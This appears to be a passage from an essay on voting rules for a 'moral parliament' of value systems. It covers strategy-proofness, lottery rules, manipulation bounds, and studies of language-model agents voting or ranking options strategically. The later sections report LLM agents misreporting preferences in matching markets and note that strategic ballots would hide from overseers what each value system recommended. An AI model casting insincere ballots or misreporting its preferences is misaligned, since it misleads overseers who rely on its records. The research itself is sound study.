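Delegates' preferences are most likely to lie along a single line when the decision is about an amount, such as how much of Kira's income to give away or how much risk an AI should accept before it asks a person. Even then, some delegates may prefer both extremes to the middle. A utilitarian delegate might want a full campaign to eradicate a disease but prefer no campaign to a half-funded one, which would save hardly anyone. Trades between motions also cause trouble, because once delegates care about combinations of decisions, their preferences no longer lie along a single line. A standing parliament exists largely to allow such trades.

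The median rule also gives a majority bloc whatever it wants. The person in Bostrom's example, who has 90% credence in egoism and 10% in utilitarianism, would never give anything to charity, because the middle delegate would always be an egoist.

### Leaving the winner to chance

A rule can also return a lottery over the options instead of a single winner. Gains from lying are then harder to define, because a ranking alone doesn't show whether Human Welfare would prefer the linguine for certain or a coin toss between the pie and the curry. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, therefore counts a rule as strategy-proof only if a false ranking can never raise a voter's expected payoff, for any payoffs consistent with the voter's true ranking.

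Gibbard proved that every strategyproof rule is a random mixture of two kinds of rule, with probabilities that do not depend on the votes. Under a unilateral rule, only one voter can affect the outcome. Under a duple rule, only two fixed options can win. *Stating the probabilistic Gibbard-Sattherthwaite Theorem* (2013) points out that these mixtures include ignoring the votes and picking an option at random, which is a mixture of rules that each elect one fixed option.

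A better example is to draw two dishes at random and hold a majority vote between them. At Kira's dinner the linguine beats both other dishes and the curry beats the pie, so Kira gets the linguine with probability two thirds, the curry with probability one third, and never the pie. Nobody can gain by lying, because each vote has only two options and the votes don't affect the draw. But on a menu of ten dishes, a dish that all 100 delegates ranked first would win only one time in five, because it would have to be one of the two drawn.

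Suppose the designers require that an option every delegate ranks first wins for certain. Then every rule in the mixture must elect it. This excludes the duple rules, because one that can elect only the pie or the linguine fails when everybody prefers the curry. A unilateral rule must also elect the curry when every delegate ranks it first. Since only one delegate's ballot affects that rule, it must elect the curry whenever that delegate ranks it first, whatever the others do. The same is true of every other dish. The only rules left draw one delegate, with fixed probabilities, and enact its favourite.

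If all delegates also have the same chance, the rule is random ballot, which draws one ballot and enacts its top choice. It is strategy-proof because a ballot matters only if the rule draws it, and then it alone decides the outcome. Kira would get the pork pie with probability 40%, the linguine with 30% and the curry with 30%.

Adding only a little chance to an ordinary rule does not escape the theorem either. Barberà (1977), in *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance*, proved that a rule that respects unanimity and gives chance only a small role, in a sense the paper makes precise, is either manipulable or dictatorial.

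Delegates could perhaps score how strongly they prefer one option to another, and a rule could use those scores to set each option's chance of winning. A theorem by Aanund Hylland, which Electowiki's *Gibbard's theorem* lists among the extensions of Gibbard's work to procedures that involve chance, shows that this does not help. If such a rule is strategy-proof and always elects a unanimous favourite, it must again draw a delegate with fixed chances and enact that delegate's favourite, so the scores delegates give to options below their first choice have no effect.

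Ties cause a further problem, and moral theories produce many of them. No Pork permits both the linguine and the curry, and if it is indifferent between them, a rule that draws one of its ballots needs some way to choose. One method is to keep both dishes and let the next ballot drawn that ranks one above the other decide. Kira would then get the pie with probability 40%, the linguine with 47.5% and the curry with 12.5%. But *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) proves that, once voters may be indifferent, no extension of the rule is both strategy-proof and efficient, even under a much weaker standard of strategy-proofness. For some rankings, either a voter gains by lying or another lottery would be better for some voters and worse for none.

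Choosing by chance is also risky. A value system with a single seat wins one decision in a hundred on average, so over a hundred decisions it has about a 63% chance of winning at least once. If its preferred option is terrible and irreversible, a single win is enough to bring it about. *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino, 2024) proposes chance-based rules only for frequent decisions that are not momentous.

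### A compromise that does not hold

Newberry and Ord nonetheless prefer a version of random ballot called proportional chances voting, which adds a round of negotiation before the lottery. They argue that it gives minorities some chance of winning, which plurality does not, and gives delegates "a strong incentive" to find good compromises, because even a small group's votes affect the lottery. Every party therefore has a reason to bargain with every other until the draw contains no ballot that anyone would badly want to avoid.

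To test the second claim, suppose each bloc values its first choice at 1 and its last choice at 0. Suppose also that every bloc that does not rank the linguine first values it at 0.8, which means the bloc would be equally happy with the linguine for certain or with an 80% chance of its favourite dish and a 20% chance of its least favourite. The table gives each bloc's expected payoffs. Vertebrate Welfare's depend on how much it likes the curry.

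| How the blocs vote | Chances of pie, linguine, curry | Human Welfare | Vertebrate Welfare | Animal Welfare | No Pork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each for its favourite | 40%, 30%, 30% | 0.64 | 0.30 to 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| All for the linguine | 0%, 100%, 0% | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Human Welfare returns to the pie | 40%, 60%, 0% | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| No Pork returns to the curry | 0%, 80%, 20% | 0.64 | 0.80 to 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

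Every bloc does better if all of them vote for the linguine than if each votes for its favourite, so they have good reason to make the deal. But Human Welfare can raise its payoff from 0.80 to 0.88 by making the deal and then voting for the pie. Animal Welfare and No Pork then fall to 0.48, less than they would get with no deal, so they have good reason to go back to voting for the curry, which returns everyone to the first row.

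This follows from the same property that makes random ballot strategy-proof. Each delegate that switches from the linguine to its favourite moves one percentage point of probability from a dish it values at 0.8 to one it values at 1, whatever the other delegates do. If a sincere vote is always a delegate's best choice, the delegate also gains by breaking a promise to vote insincerely, and a vote for a compromise is usually insincere. Heitzig and colleagues therefore reach the opposite conclusion to Newberry and Ord, writing that voters under random ballot have no incentive to choose a compromise even when it is everybody's second choice.

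The two sides disagree because they make different assumptions about promises. Newberry and Ord assume that delegates will keep their deals, which they can stipulate because their parliament is imagined. They say in a footnote that their rule differs from "Random Dictator", another name for random ballot, because delegates bargain first. But both rules count votes the same way, and the bargaining matters only if something makes delegates keep their word when they vote. In a real parliament, delegates could have reason to do so if they expect future votes or can read one another's code.

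Even with binding promises, the delegates could not, by bargaining over this dinner alone, all agree on the lentil curry, the result Newberry and Ord expect. Human Welfare ranks the curry last and can give the pie a 40% chance by voting for it, so it would need a concession on some other motion. Without that concession, the curry can win for certain only if the three smaller blocs agree on it and the parliament then enacts the option with the most votes, which is in fact how Newberry and Ord want the parliament to decide.

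### The pretended lottery

Under Bostrom's trick, the delegates expect a lottery, but the option with the most votes always wins. If they expected a majority vote, a bloc with more than 50% of the seats would have absolute power. Because they expect a lottery, a bloc with 51 of 100 seats still has an interest in what the other 49 do. Newberry and Ord adopt the trick because a real lottery could let an option that almost every delegate shuns win by luck.

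The trick can make an option that most delegates oppose win in another way. In 2014 a participant in the LessWrong discussion of the parliamentary model pointed out that delegates who expect a lottery have no reason to concentrate their votes. Suppose 89 delegates agree that it is very important to do one of nine things and care little which, while 11 delegates want something that the 89 think is terrible. In a real lottery, the 89 would have an 89% chance of success however they divided their votes, so they may as well vote for their slight favourites. But the option with the most votes actually wins, so if none of the nine gets more than ten votes, the terrible option wins with 11.

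Kira's dinner has the same flaw. Her delegates expect a lottery, so their best strategy is to vote for their favourites. Unless they can enforce a deal, the count is 40, 30 and 30, and the parliament serves the pie. Under an open plurality vote, No Pork could prevent this by switching to the linguine, but delegates who expect a lottery do not know that they should switch.

A reply in the same discussion blamed plurality voting with more than two options and suggested two-way votes or approval voting. Either could prevent the split in the example with 89 delegates. But a chain of two-way votes is open to manipulation, and under approval voting a delegate's best ballot can depend on how the others vote. To use either method well, delegates would also need to know how the parliament really counts the votes, which the trick depends on hiding.

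Real parliamentarians would see through the trick in time, as Newberry and Ord admit, and delegates in a standing parliament that keep records would do so quickly. If the lottery were real, a pie with 40% of the votes would win ten dinners in a row only about once in ten thousand tries. Delegates built on language models might know about the trick from the start, since Bostrom's description of it has been on the public web since 2009. Once delegates stop believing in the lottery, they face ordinary plurality voting, with the incentives to vote strategically that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem describes.

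### Making the compromise hold

A real lottery can support a compromise if it is kept as the penalty for failing to agree. *Some chance for consensus* (Heitzig and Simmons, 2010) proposes the simplest version, in which each voter secretly submits two ballots, one for a consensus option and one for their favourite. If every consensus ballot names the same option, that option wins. Otherwise the rule draws one of the favourite ballots at random and enacts it.

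In their example, six members of a group of ten favour A, four favour B, and all like C almost as much as their favourite. If a majority vote decides whenever consensus fails, the six can block C and get A. If a lottery decides instead, blocking C gives the six only a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of B, so they are better off agreeing to C.

The method also fixes the problem at Kira's dinner. Suppose every bloc names the linguine as the consensus. If Human Welfare names the pie instead, the rule falls back on the lottery over favourites. Human Welfare then gets 0.64 instead of 0.80, and No Pork and Animal Welfare each get 0.54 instead of 0.80. Under random ballot, Human Welfare could withdraw its own vote for the linguine and still benefit from the other blocs' votes, but here its defection cancels theirs too. A bloc never gains by lying on the favourite ballot either, because that ballot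 counts only in the lottery.

Voting for the linguine is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that no bloc gains by departing from it alone, but there are others. If the blocs name different options as the consensus, no single bloc can create agreement by changing its ballot, so they may get stuck with the lottery. Heitzig and Simmons rule out these failures by assuming that voters can talk beforehand and that groups can change their votes together. Suppose also that at least one option is better than the lottery for some voters and worse for none. Voters can then agree on a suitable option of this kind, and no group can gain by departing from the agreement. The method is still consistent with Gibbard's theorem, because a voter's best consensus ballot depends on what the others write on theirs.

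A single stubborn delegate can also wreck the agreement for the other 99. Heitzig and colleagues therefore designed Maximal Partial Consensus, or MaxParC, which lets voters support a compromise on condition that enough others do. Each voter rates every option from 0 to 100. A rating of 10 means the voter approves the option if fewer than 10% of voters withhold approval. A rating of 100 is unconditional approval, and 0 is refusal. After the approvals are determined, a ballot is drawn, and the option on it with the most approvals overall wins, counting only options that ballot approves.

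The approvals need to be conditional. If they were unconditional and every bloc approved both the linguine and its own favourite, the linguine would win for certain. But Human Welfare could withdraw its approval and keep the other 60 ballots on the linguine, which would give it 0.88 again. Suppose instead that Human Welfare, Animal Welfare and No Pork all rate the linguine at 10, and Vertebrate Welfare rates it at 100. If Human Welfare withdraws, 40% of the delegates no longer approve the linguine, so Animal Welfare and No Pork drop out automatically and the lottery returns to 40, 30 and 30. The same happens if Animal Welfare withdraws its ten delegates, but up to nine delegates can refuse without ending the deal.

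Blocs still have reason to choose their ratings strategically. If all three rated the linguine at 50, Human Welfare could defect without triggering the lottery. If they rated it at 1, a single stray delegate would trigger it. A bloc must estimate how many delegates will refuse the compromise for their own reasons, and any margin it leaves for them also lets a small bloc take advantage of the others.

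The other rule in the same paper, the Nash Lottery, asks each voter to score the options and picks the lottery that maximises the sum of the logarithms of the voters' expected scores. The logarithm heavily penalises leaving any voter with almost nothing, so each group keeps influence in proportion to its size. With sincere scores, Kira's delegates get the linguine for certain. But if Human Welfare falsely gives the linguine a score of 0, and Vertebrate Welfare does not care much for the curry, the rule gives the pie 40% and the linguine 60%. Human Welfare again gets 0.88. Hylland's theorem guarantees that a rule that uses scores in this way can sometimes be manipulated like this. Heitzig and colleagues expect the compromise to survive in an equilibrium where the other voters also score strategically, but they prove this in full only for MaxParC.

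In an earlier version of the work, *Fair and efficient collective decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, Heitzig and Simmons also simulated both rules and eight other methods on more than 2.5 million invented decisions. They scored each voter's satisfaction from 0% for the least preferred option to 100% for the favourite. Plurality, approval voting, score voting and instant runoff averaged about 67%, MaxParC and the Nash Lottery 61%, and random ballot 57%. MaxParC's most likely winner had a 65% chance of winning on average, so the outcome often depended heavily on chance.

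In these simulations, strategic voters gained no clear advantage over voters who followed a simple rule of thumb. That is encouraging, but the strategic voters only used trial and error or adjusted their ballots to what other factions were doing, and AI delegates might plan much further ahead. The simulations also suggest that majorities would resist such a rule. In a typical decision, a majority of the simulated voters preferred the results of the ordinary majority methods. When Heitzig and colleagues later let people choose between MaxParC and plurality voting to divide real money, many chose MaxParC, but those in the majority strongly preferred plurality voting.

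## How often could a delegate gain by voting insincerely, and how hard is the gain to find?

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem leaves open how common manipulable profiles are, and whether a delegate facing one would notice.

### Counting the profiles

A small parliament has few enough possible profiles to check them all. Each of Kira's four blocs can rank three dishes in six ways, which gives 6⁴ = 1,296 profiles. If the rule is plurality and ties go to whichever dish Human Welfare votes for, some bloc can gain by voting insincerely in 216 of them, or one in six.

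In two thirds of these cases, Vertebrate Welfare and No Pork split their votes between the two dishes that Human Welfare likes less, and one of them could keep its least favourite dish from winning by voting for the other's choice. In the rest, those two blocs agree on a dish, and Human Welfare or Animal Welfare could defeat it by voting for the other's choice. Two of the six possible ballots put the right dish first, so a bloc in this position that picked a ballot at random would gain one time in three.

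A count like this covers one rule at a time. In *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives*, Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011) proved a minimum for every rule with three options. The minimum depends on the rule's distance, ε, from the rules that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem exempts, in which one voter dictates or only two options can win. This distance is the share of profiles at which the winner would have to change to turn the rule into an exempt one.

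If each voter's ranking is drawn uniformly at random and one voter then switches to a random ballot, there is some chance that the switch gets that voter a better result. Summed over all voters, these chances come to at least a constant times ε⁶, or a constant times ε² if the rule treats all options alike. Neither lower bound shrinks as the number of voters grows, but the constant in the ε⁶ bound is so small that the bound gives little information about any particular parliament.

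The proof uses a quantitative version of Arrow's theorem. If a voter rarely gains by replacing a sincere ballot with a random one, then the rule's choice between two options can depend only a little on where voters place the third. Such a rule nearly meets Arrow's requirements, so the theorem implies that it must be close to an exempt rule.

Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, extended the result to four or more options, but only for rules that treat all options alike. Many real rules don't, because a tie-break that treats voters equally often has to favour some option, and a system may have to exclude certain outcomes, as a search engine does in child-safe mode. An AI's designers would probably forbid some options too, whatever the delegates wanted.

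Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, removed this restriction. With n voters and k options, they proved that the share of profiles at which somebody can gain is at least

ε¹⁵ / (10³⁹ · n⁶⁷ · k¹⁶⁶).

Kira's plurality rule elects something other than Human Welfare's favourite at 4 profiles in 27, so ε is about 0.15. With four voters and three options, the formula's lower bound on the share of manipulable profiles is less than one in 10¹⁷⁰, while the true share is one in six. Even the original theorem gives a better guarantee here, since it implies that at least one profile in 1,296 is manipulable.

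Mossel and Rácz say that their bound is not tight and that they did not try to make it so. They wanted to settle how fast the share of manipulable profiles can shrink. Because the number of voters n and the number of options k appear in the bound only as fixed powers, adding voters or options cannot make manipulable profiles exponentially rare unless the rule also moves close to a dictatorship or to a choice between two options.

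### Why four blocs are not random voters

All of these results assume impartial culture, meaning that each voter is equally likely to hold any ranking, independently of the other voters. Friedgut and colleagues point out that no such theorem could hold for every distribution of profiles, because for any rule one can choose a distribution that produces only profiles where nobody can gain.

Impartial culture is a poor model of a parliament of value systems. Under it, Animal Welfare has a one-in-three chance of ranking the pork pie first. It also treats each decision as an independent draw, whereas a value system ranks similar menus in similar ways. If Kira's parliament voted on the same three dishes every evening, the profile would be the same each time. Vertebrate Welfare and No Pork would then each have a profitable insincere ballot every evening under plurality, while no bloc would ever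 have one under the Borda count, and the average over all 1,296 profiles would not predict either result.

Bloc size also matters. When many equal voters vote independently, a single voter can seldom gain by voting insincerely, because one vote matters only in a near-tie. Friedgut and colleagues note that under plurality with n voters, the share of profiles at which any given voter can gain shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. But each bloc in Kira's parliament casts between 10 and 40 of the 100 votes together. If she expanded it to 1,000 seats and kept the proportions, the share of manipulable profiles would still be one in six. Adding seats therefore can't make insincere voting rarer as long as delegates of one value system vote together.

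Simulations based on real preferences suggest that the choice of rule matters more. In work described by Nokia, François Durand generated elections from people's Netflix film ratings and checked whether any group of voters could gain by voting insincerely together. Some group could do so in more than 80% of elections under plurality, over 40% under a two-round system, and fewer than 5% under instant runoff and its close relatives. These figures probably overstate the danger from any fixed set of blocs, since Durand counted an election as vulnerable if any group could gain.

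Even if delegates usually can't gain by voting insincerely, they may be able to in a particular parliament. At Kira's dinner, the result under instant runoff depends on the tie-break. If the tie-break eliminates the curry, no bloc can improve on the result by voting insincerely. If it eliminates the linguine, Human Welfare can rank the linguine first, giving it 70 first places, and get its second choice instead of its last.

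### Hiding the gain behind a hard computation

Even where gains are common, a delegate still has to find them. In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proposed that this difficulty could protect a voting rule. If finding a profitable ballot takes too much computing, voters might as well vote sincerely, and a rule that is manipulable in theory would be safe in practice. As Friedgut and colleagues recount, the three constructed a voting rule for which finding a profitable ballot is NP-hard. Bartholdi and James Orlin then proved the same for the single transferable vote, which is instant runoff when only one winner is elected.

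A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. A method is "fast" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and whether one exists is the open question of P versus NP.

These results are of limited help to a parliament because finding a manipulation becomes hard only as the number of options grows. A single voter choosing among three options has only six possible rankings and can work out the winner for each. With five options there are 120 rankings, and with ten there are about 3.6 million, which a computer can still check easily. Friedgut and colleagues remark that with a fixed number of options, a single voter's manipulation cannot be computationally hard.

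Coordinating the ballots of many voters can be NP-hard under some rules, even when there are few options. This difficulty also disappears when delegates vote in blocs, because there are so few blocs to coordinate. Kira's three smaller blocs have only 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 joint ballots to try.

Even with long menus, NP-hardness is a weak defence. It means that no fast method solves every instance (unless P equals NP), but most instances may still be easy. Isaksson and colleagues studied what happens when a randomly chosen voter in a random profile shuffles four neighbouring options on their ballot at random. If the rule treats options alike and is far from dictatorial, the voter benefits often enough that a computer could find gains by trial and error. They conclude that computational hardness "cannot hide manipulations completely", and Mossel and Rácz extended the conclusion to rules that favour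 some options.

Friedgut and colleagues thought the defence might still hold, because real votes are far from uniform and the theorems don't rule out that only a few voters can efficiently find a profitable ballot.

Experiments on the single transferable vote are less encouraging for the defence. The running time of an existing algorithm for a single manipulator grows as 1.62^m, where m is the number of options. For ten options, 1.62^m is about 125, while there are 3.6 million possible rankings. *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (2010) sped up the algorithm by skipping branches of the search in which the manipulator's preferred option is eliminated and by stopping at the first successful ballot. On the largest problems, these changes cut the time from several hours to a couple of minutes on a desktop computer of the period.

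*Manipulability of Single Transferable Vote* (2009) likewise found that a limited search was usually enough, including for votes sampled from a faculty hiring committee. It also describes earlier work that found a hard case, in which votes are highly correlated and the election is "hung". That sounds a little like a parliament of blocs whose delegates vote alike, but a single uncorrelated voter made the problem easy.

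### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-hardness also leaves open how slow the best method must be. A method that doesn't count as fast can still be far quicker than trying everything. To argue that no method is much better than trying everything, researchers relied on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of simple logical conditions can all hold at once. Under the hypothesis, the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables.

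*On the Complexity of the Two-Stage Majoritarian Rule* (2023) also used the assumption, along with a stronger variant, to argue that brute force is essentially the best possible method for several problems of election control. In these problems, an organiser tries to change the result by adding or removing voters or options. Election control is different from insincere voting, but it should interest anyone worried about who sets a parliament's agenda.

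AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, which also refuted the stronger variant that implies it. A computer checked OpenAI's proof step by step, the Turkish technology site Tamindir reports in *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026), and Anthropic published its own proof with files for the same kind of check. Lower bounds that begin "unless the hypothesis fails" are still correct as conditional statements, but they no longer rule anything out. The control problems might still take exponential time, but the argument that they must has lost its support, as has any similar argument about finding an insincere ballot. Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis with Russell Impagliazzo, says in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) that the research built around it "would not simply disappear".

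The results of Bartholdi and his co-authors still hold because they assume only that P differs from NP. The new 3-SAT algorithms do not settle whether it does, as Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) explains. They beat exponential time, but their running time still grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, so they are not fast in the technical sense. They also bring no practical speedup yet. According to Tamindir, Anthropic's own paper notes that the result has no bearing on solving formulas in practice. The refutation does not affect a parliament that chooses among a handful of options, because computational hardness never protected it from strategic voting.

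### Learning to manipulate from partial information

Limiting what delegates know about each other's ballots may prevent insincere voting better than making a beneficial ballot hard to compute. A delegate that knows every other ballot can test each of its own possible ballots, but one that knows only a little about the others has to guess which insincere ballot will improve the outcome for it on average.

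Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, measured how well neural networks learn to make this guess. They trained over 100,000 small networks, in 26 sizes, on elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network chose a ranking to submit for one voter. It received the value that voter placed on each candidate and one of six kinds of partial information about the election, such as how many first places each candidate had or which candidate would beat which head to head. They scored the ranking by how much more value it gave the voter than the sincere ranking, divided by the difference in value between the voter's best and worst candidates.

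Among the eight voting rules tested, Borda was easy to exploit. Networks could learn to do it knowing only which candidate beat which head-to-head, and they could be smaller than the networks needed to exploit a more resistant rule. Instant runoff held up well against networks with partial information, although an ideal manipulator who knew every ballot could gain considerably under it.

Minimax and Split Cycle were the least manipulable rules overall, and both always elect a Condorcet winner if there is one. Minimax picks the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest. Split Cycle deletes the narrowest victory in every cycle and elects whoever is left undefeated. When Holliday and colleagues placed voters and candidates at random points on a plane and had voters prefer nearer candidates, even the best networks could not learn to profit from insincere voting under either rule.

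The gain depended heavily on the kind of information a network had. With six candidates, knowing how many first places each candidate had helped only under plurality, and perhaps slightly under Borda. Knowing only who would win if everyone voted sincerely gave a network 30–40% of the ideal manipulator's profit under instant runoff, but almost nothing, or a loss, under Minimax and Split Cycle. A standing parliament that publishes its results would give delegates this kind of information at every sitting, and one that publishes full rankings would give them much more.

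The experiment also included Nanson's method, which repeatedly eliminates candidates with below-average Borda scores. Finding a ballot that elects a chosen candidate under this method is NP-hard when the number of candidates can grow. Networks still learned to gain by voting insincerely under two of the three ways of generating preferences, another sign that worst-case hardness offers little protection against strategic voting.

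These figures are hard to transfer to Kira's parliament, partly because each network had one vote, like every other voter, rather than a bloc of 30, and the other voters were always sincere. Adding candidates seems to help sincere voters a little. As the number of candidates rose from three to six, an ideal manipulator could gain more, but the networks captured a smaller share of that gain. Holliday and colleagues could not go beyond six candidates with this method, because a network needs a separate output for every possible ranking.

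### What language models do

The delegates in a parliament would probably be language models, which can read a description of the voting rule and reason about it. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether such models can find a ballot that improves the result for them. A model receives its true ranking, the ballots of four other voters, the voting rule and the tie-break, and returns a ballot. An oracle program tries every possible ballot for the model and records which ones would have improved the result.

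The benchmark has 600 elections, with three, four or five options, under plurality, Borda, approval voting, instant runoff and a pairwise majority rule. The model's voter can gain by voting insincerely in only half of them, so the benchmark can detect both missed gains and insincere votes when no gain is possible. Each election comes with four prompts. One asks for a sincere ballot, one asks for the best obtainable winner, one stresses the importance of honest voting, and one casts the model as an expert in voting theory.

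Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues report only baselines for comparison, with no results for language models. A program that picks a valid ballot at random finds a profitable one in 22% of the elections where one exists. Its other ballots often make the result worse, so on average it improves the result by only 0.05 places in the voter's ranking, compared with 1.26 for the best possible ballot.

Blind choice succeeds most often under instant runoff, at 30%, and least often under Borda, at 13%. The benchmark includes equal numbers of manipulable elections for every rule, so it leaves out how often each rule produces them, and it gives the voter full information. It therefore measures something different from Holliday and colleagues' study, which appeared to find the reverse.

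A delegate that has full information and can run code should have little trouble finding the gain. The oracle never has to check more than 120 ballots, and a delegate could write the same program. Whether a delegate would look for an insincere ballot and cast it depends on its dispositions, and the closest evidence on those comes from a different kind of collective decision.

Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash act for applicants in simulated markets for jobs, high schools and nurseries. Five agents, who all knew one another's preferences, each submitted a ranking of five places, and a fixed procedure assigned each agent one place. They ran each combination of model, market, preferences and procedure 100 times.

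Under the Boston mechanism, each school or employer fills its place from the applicants who ranked it first, and considers those who ranked it lower only if the place is still open. An applicant rejected by their first choice may find their second choice already filled, so they can do better by ranking a safer option first. No Pork has much the same reason to abandon the curry under plurality. The agents often misreported under the Boston mechanism, and those that did usually got the same place they would have got by reporting honestly, or one they preferred.

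The agents were much more honest where honesty was the best strategy. In random serial dictatorship, applicants choose in a random order, and the agents reported truthfully in 99–100% of cases. Deferred acceptance lets schools hold applications provisionally, so being rejected by a first choice doesn't hurt an applicant's chances at other schools. Under this mechanism, the agents were truthful 95% of the time in the two sets of preferences used for comparison with people, who were truthful about 55% of the time.

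Hoshino and colleagues also tested a modified version of deferred acceptance that gives applicants better places overall but sometimes rewards a false ranking. The agents ranked truthfully 87% of the time, compared with about 70% for people. Their false rankings often left them worse off, even when their preferences made it possible to gain from one. Hoshino and colleagues could not tell whether the agents had misunderstood the rules or reasoned their way into a bad strategy.

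These agents look roughly like voters who lie when the gain is obvious and are clumsy when it is harder to see. Future agents may be less clumsy, since the researchers ran GPT-5.2 with its extended reasoning switched off and neither model is among the strongest now. Matching also differs from voting because each agent gets its own place, whereas voters share a single decision.

The agents did not always rank their options honestly, even when honesty was best. Under top trading cycles, a procedure in which applicants swap their priority at different schools, an applicant never gains by submitting a false ranking. Gemini's truth-telling rate under this procedure was mostly between 70% and 90%, lower than under the modified mechanism where lying could help. Averaged over all the procedures, the agents told the truth about four percentage points less often when the scenario involved jobs than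 when it involved schools or nurseries.

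## Does insincere voting make the parliament's decisions worse?

When Kira's delegates choose dinner by plurality, No Pork's insincere vote replaces the pork pie, which 60 of the 100 delegates rank last, with the linguine, the Condorcet winner. This is a reason to doubt the assumption, found in most writing on voting, that a profitable insincere ballot is bad for the group.

### Equal seats, unequal skill

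The case against strategic voting is strongest when one bloc is better at it than another. Suppose two blocs, Relief and Learning, have 50 seats each and must give a sum of money to a hospital, a school or a football stadium. Relief, which cares most about suffering, ranks the hospital first, then the school, then the stadium. Learning, which cares most about knowledge, ranks the school first, then the hospital, then the stadium. The parliament uses the Borda count and breaks ties by lot.

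| Who buries the other's favourite | Hospital | School | Stadium | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 150 | 150 | 0 | Hospital or school, by lot |
| Relief only | 150 | 100 | 50 | Hospital |
| Both | 100 | 100 | 100 | Any of the three, by lot |

With sincere votes, each bloc gets its favourite half the time, which seems right for equal seats. If only Relief ranks the school below the stadium, the hospital wins every time. Relief could win this way with just 34 seats, beating a sincere Learning bloc of 66 by 134 points to 132.

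If Learning also votes insincerely, the stadium, which both blocs rank last, wins one time in three. This threat may not deter Relief, because Learning does better to vote sincerely and accept the hospital if it values the hospital more than half as much as the school.

The ballots also stop being a reliable record of what the two value systems prefer. Anyone who read the record of the last vote would wrongly conclude that Relief prefers stadiums to schools and that Learning prefers stadiums to hospitals. If people rely on that record to understand why an AI acted as it did, false ballots mislead them even when the outcome is acceptable.

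### A defence of strategic voting

*In Praise of Manipulation* (Dowding and van Hees, 2006) argues that supporters of democracy should worry less about strategic voting. It first addresses the charge that such voting is dishonest. Some supporters of Ralph Nader voted for Al Gore in the 2000 US presidential election because they thought Nader could not win and wanted to stop George W. Bush. Dowding and van Hees think these voters did not lie, just as somebody who buys beer because they can't afford champagne has not lied about preferring champagne. They call such a vote "sincere manipulation", since the voter votes for the result they are trying to bring about. A vote is not sincere in this sense when the voter supports one option in order to help another, as Relief does when it raises the stadium to help the hospital.

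Dowding and van Hees prove that some rules never make this second kind of vote necessary. The rules are those under which a winning option still wins if some voters move it to the top of their ballots, however they rearrange the rest. If a group can make Y win by submitting false ballots, Y still wins when they move it to the top of those ballots, so they could have voted for Y openly. The Borda count lacks this property, but plurality has it, because moving the winner to the top of a ballot can only add to its votes.

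In Kira's parliament, under plurality with ties going to Human Welfare's choice, whenever a bloc gains by voting insincerely, at least 50 of the 100 delegates prefer the new winning dish to the old one. This is because the blocs voting for the new winner hold at least 50 seats and all prefer it to the old one. The Borda count doesn't guarantee this, and under it Human Welfare buried the linguine against the wishes of 60 delegates.

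The rest of the paper answers five objections that Satterthwaite raised in his doctoral thesis. He argued that strategic voting rewards skilled voters, wastes effort on learning what others want, gives people reason to hide their preferences, obscures what representatives really think, and makes results depend on voters' guesses. Dowding and van Hees reply that most of these problems come from unequal information, and that the chance to vote strategically gives citizens a reason to learn how their voting system works and what their neighbours want. They add that people can hide their preferences under a strategy-proof rule too. For example, in a two-candidate race, Bush supporters might pose as Gore supporters so that Gore's real supporters think he is safe and stay at home.

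These replies are less convincing for a parliament of delegates. Learning about one's neighbours is good for citizens and for democratic life, but delegates exist to reach decisions, so what they learn about each other matters only if the decisions improve. This knowledge might help them find compromises, but it would also help them choose whom to exploit. On the fourth objection, Dowding and van Hees answer that constituents mainly need to know how their representatives vote. But an AI's overseers need to know what each value system recommended, which a strategic ballot hides.

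Dowding and van Hees think the objection about guesswork is perhaps the strongest, and concede that manipulation may have very bad results in some cases. The earlier vote by Kira's delegates is one such case. All three smaller blocs tried to stop her from eating the pie at once, each assuming that the others would not change their votes, and as a result she ate it.

### Do strategic voters raise total welfare?

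The philosopher Aki Lehtinen claims that strategic voting usually improves results because it lets voters show how strongly they feel. A plurality ballot doesn't record whether a voter's second choice is almost as good as the first or almost as bad as the last. But voters who like their second choice a lot are more likely to abandon a hopeless favourite for it. In a large electorate, an option that many people like fairly well therefore gains many strategic votes and loses few, an effect Lehtinen calls counterbalancing.

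Lehtinen (2008), in *The welfare consequences of strategic behaviour under approval and plurality voting*, simulated 2,000 elections for each set of assumptions, with 2,001 voters and three candidates. Each voter received random values for the candidates and a noisy estimate of each candidate's support. Sincere voters ignored the estimate, while strategic voters used it to work out which ties they might break and voted for whichever candidate offered the largest expected gain. Lehtinen counted how often the candidate with the highest total value across all voters won.

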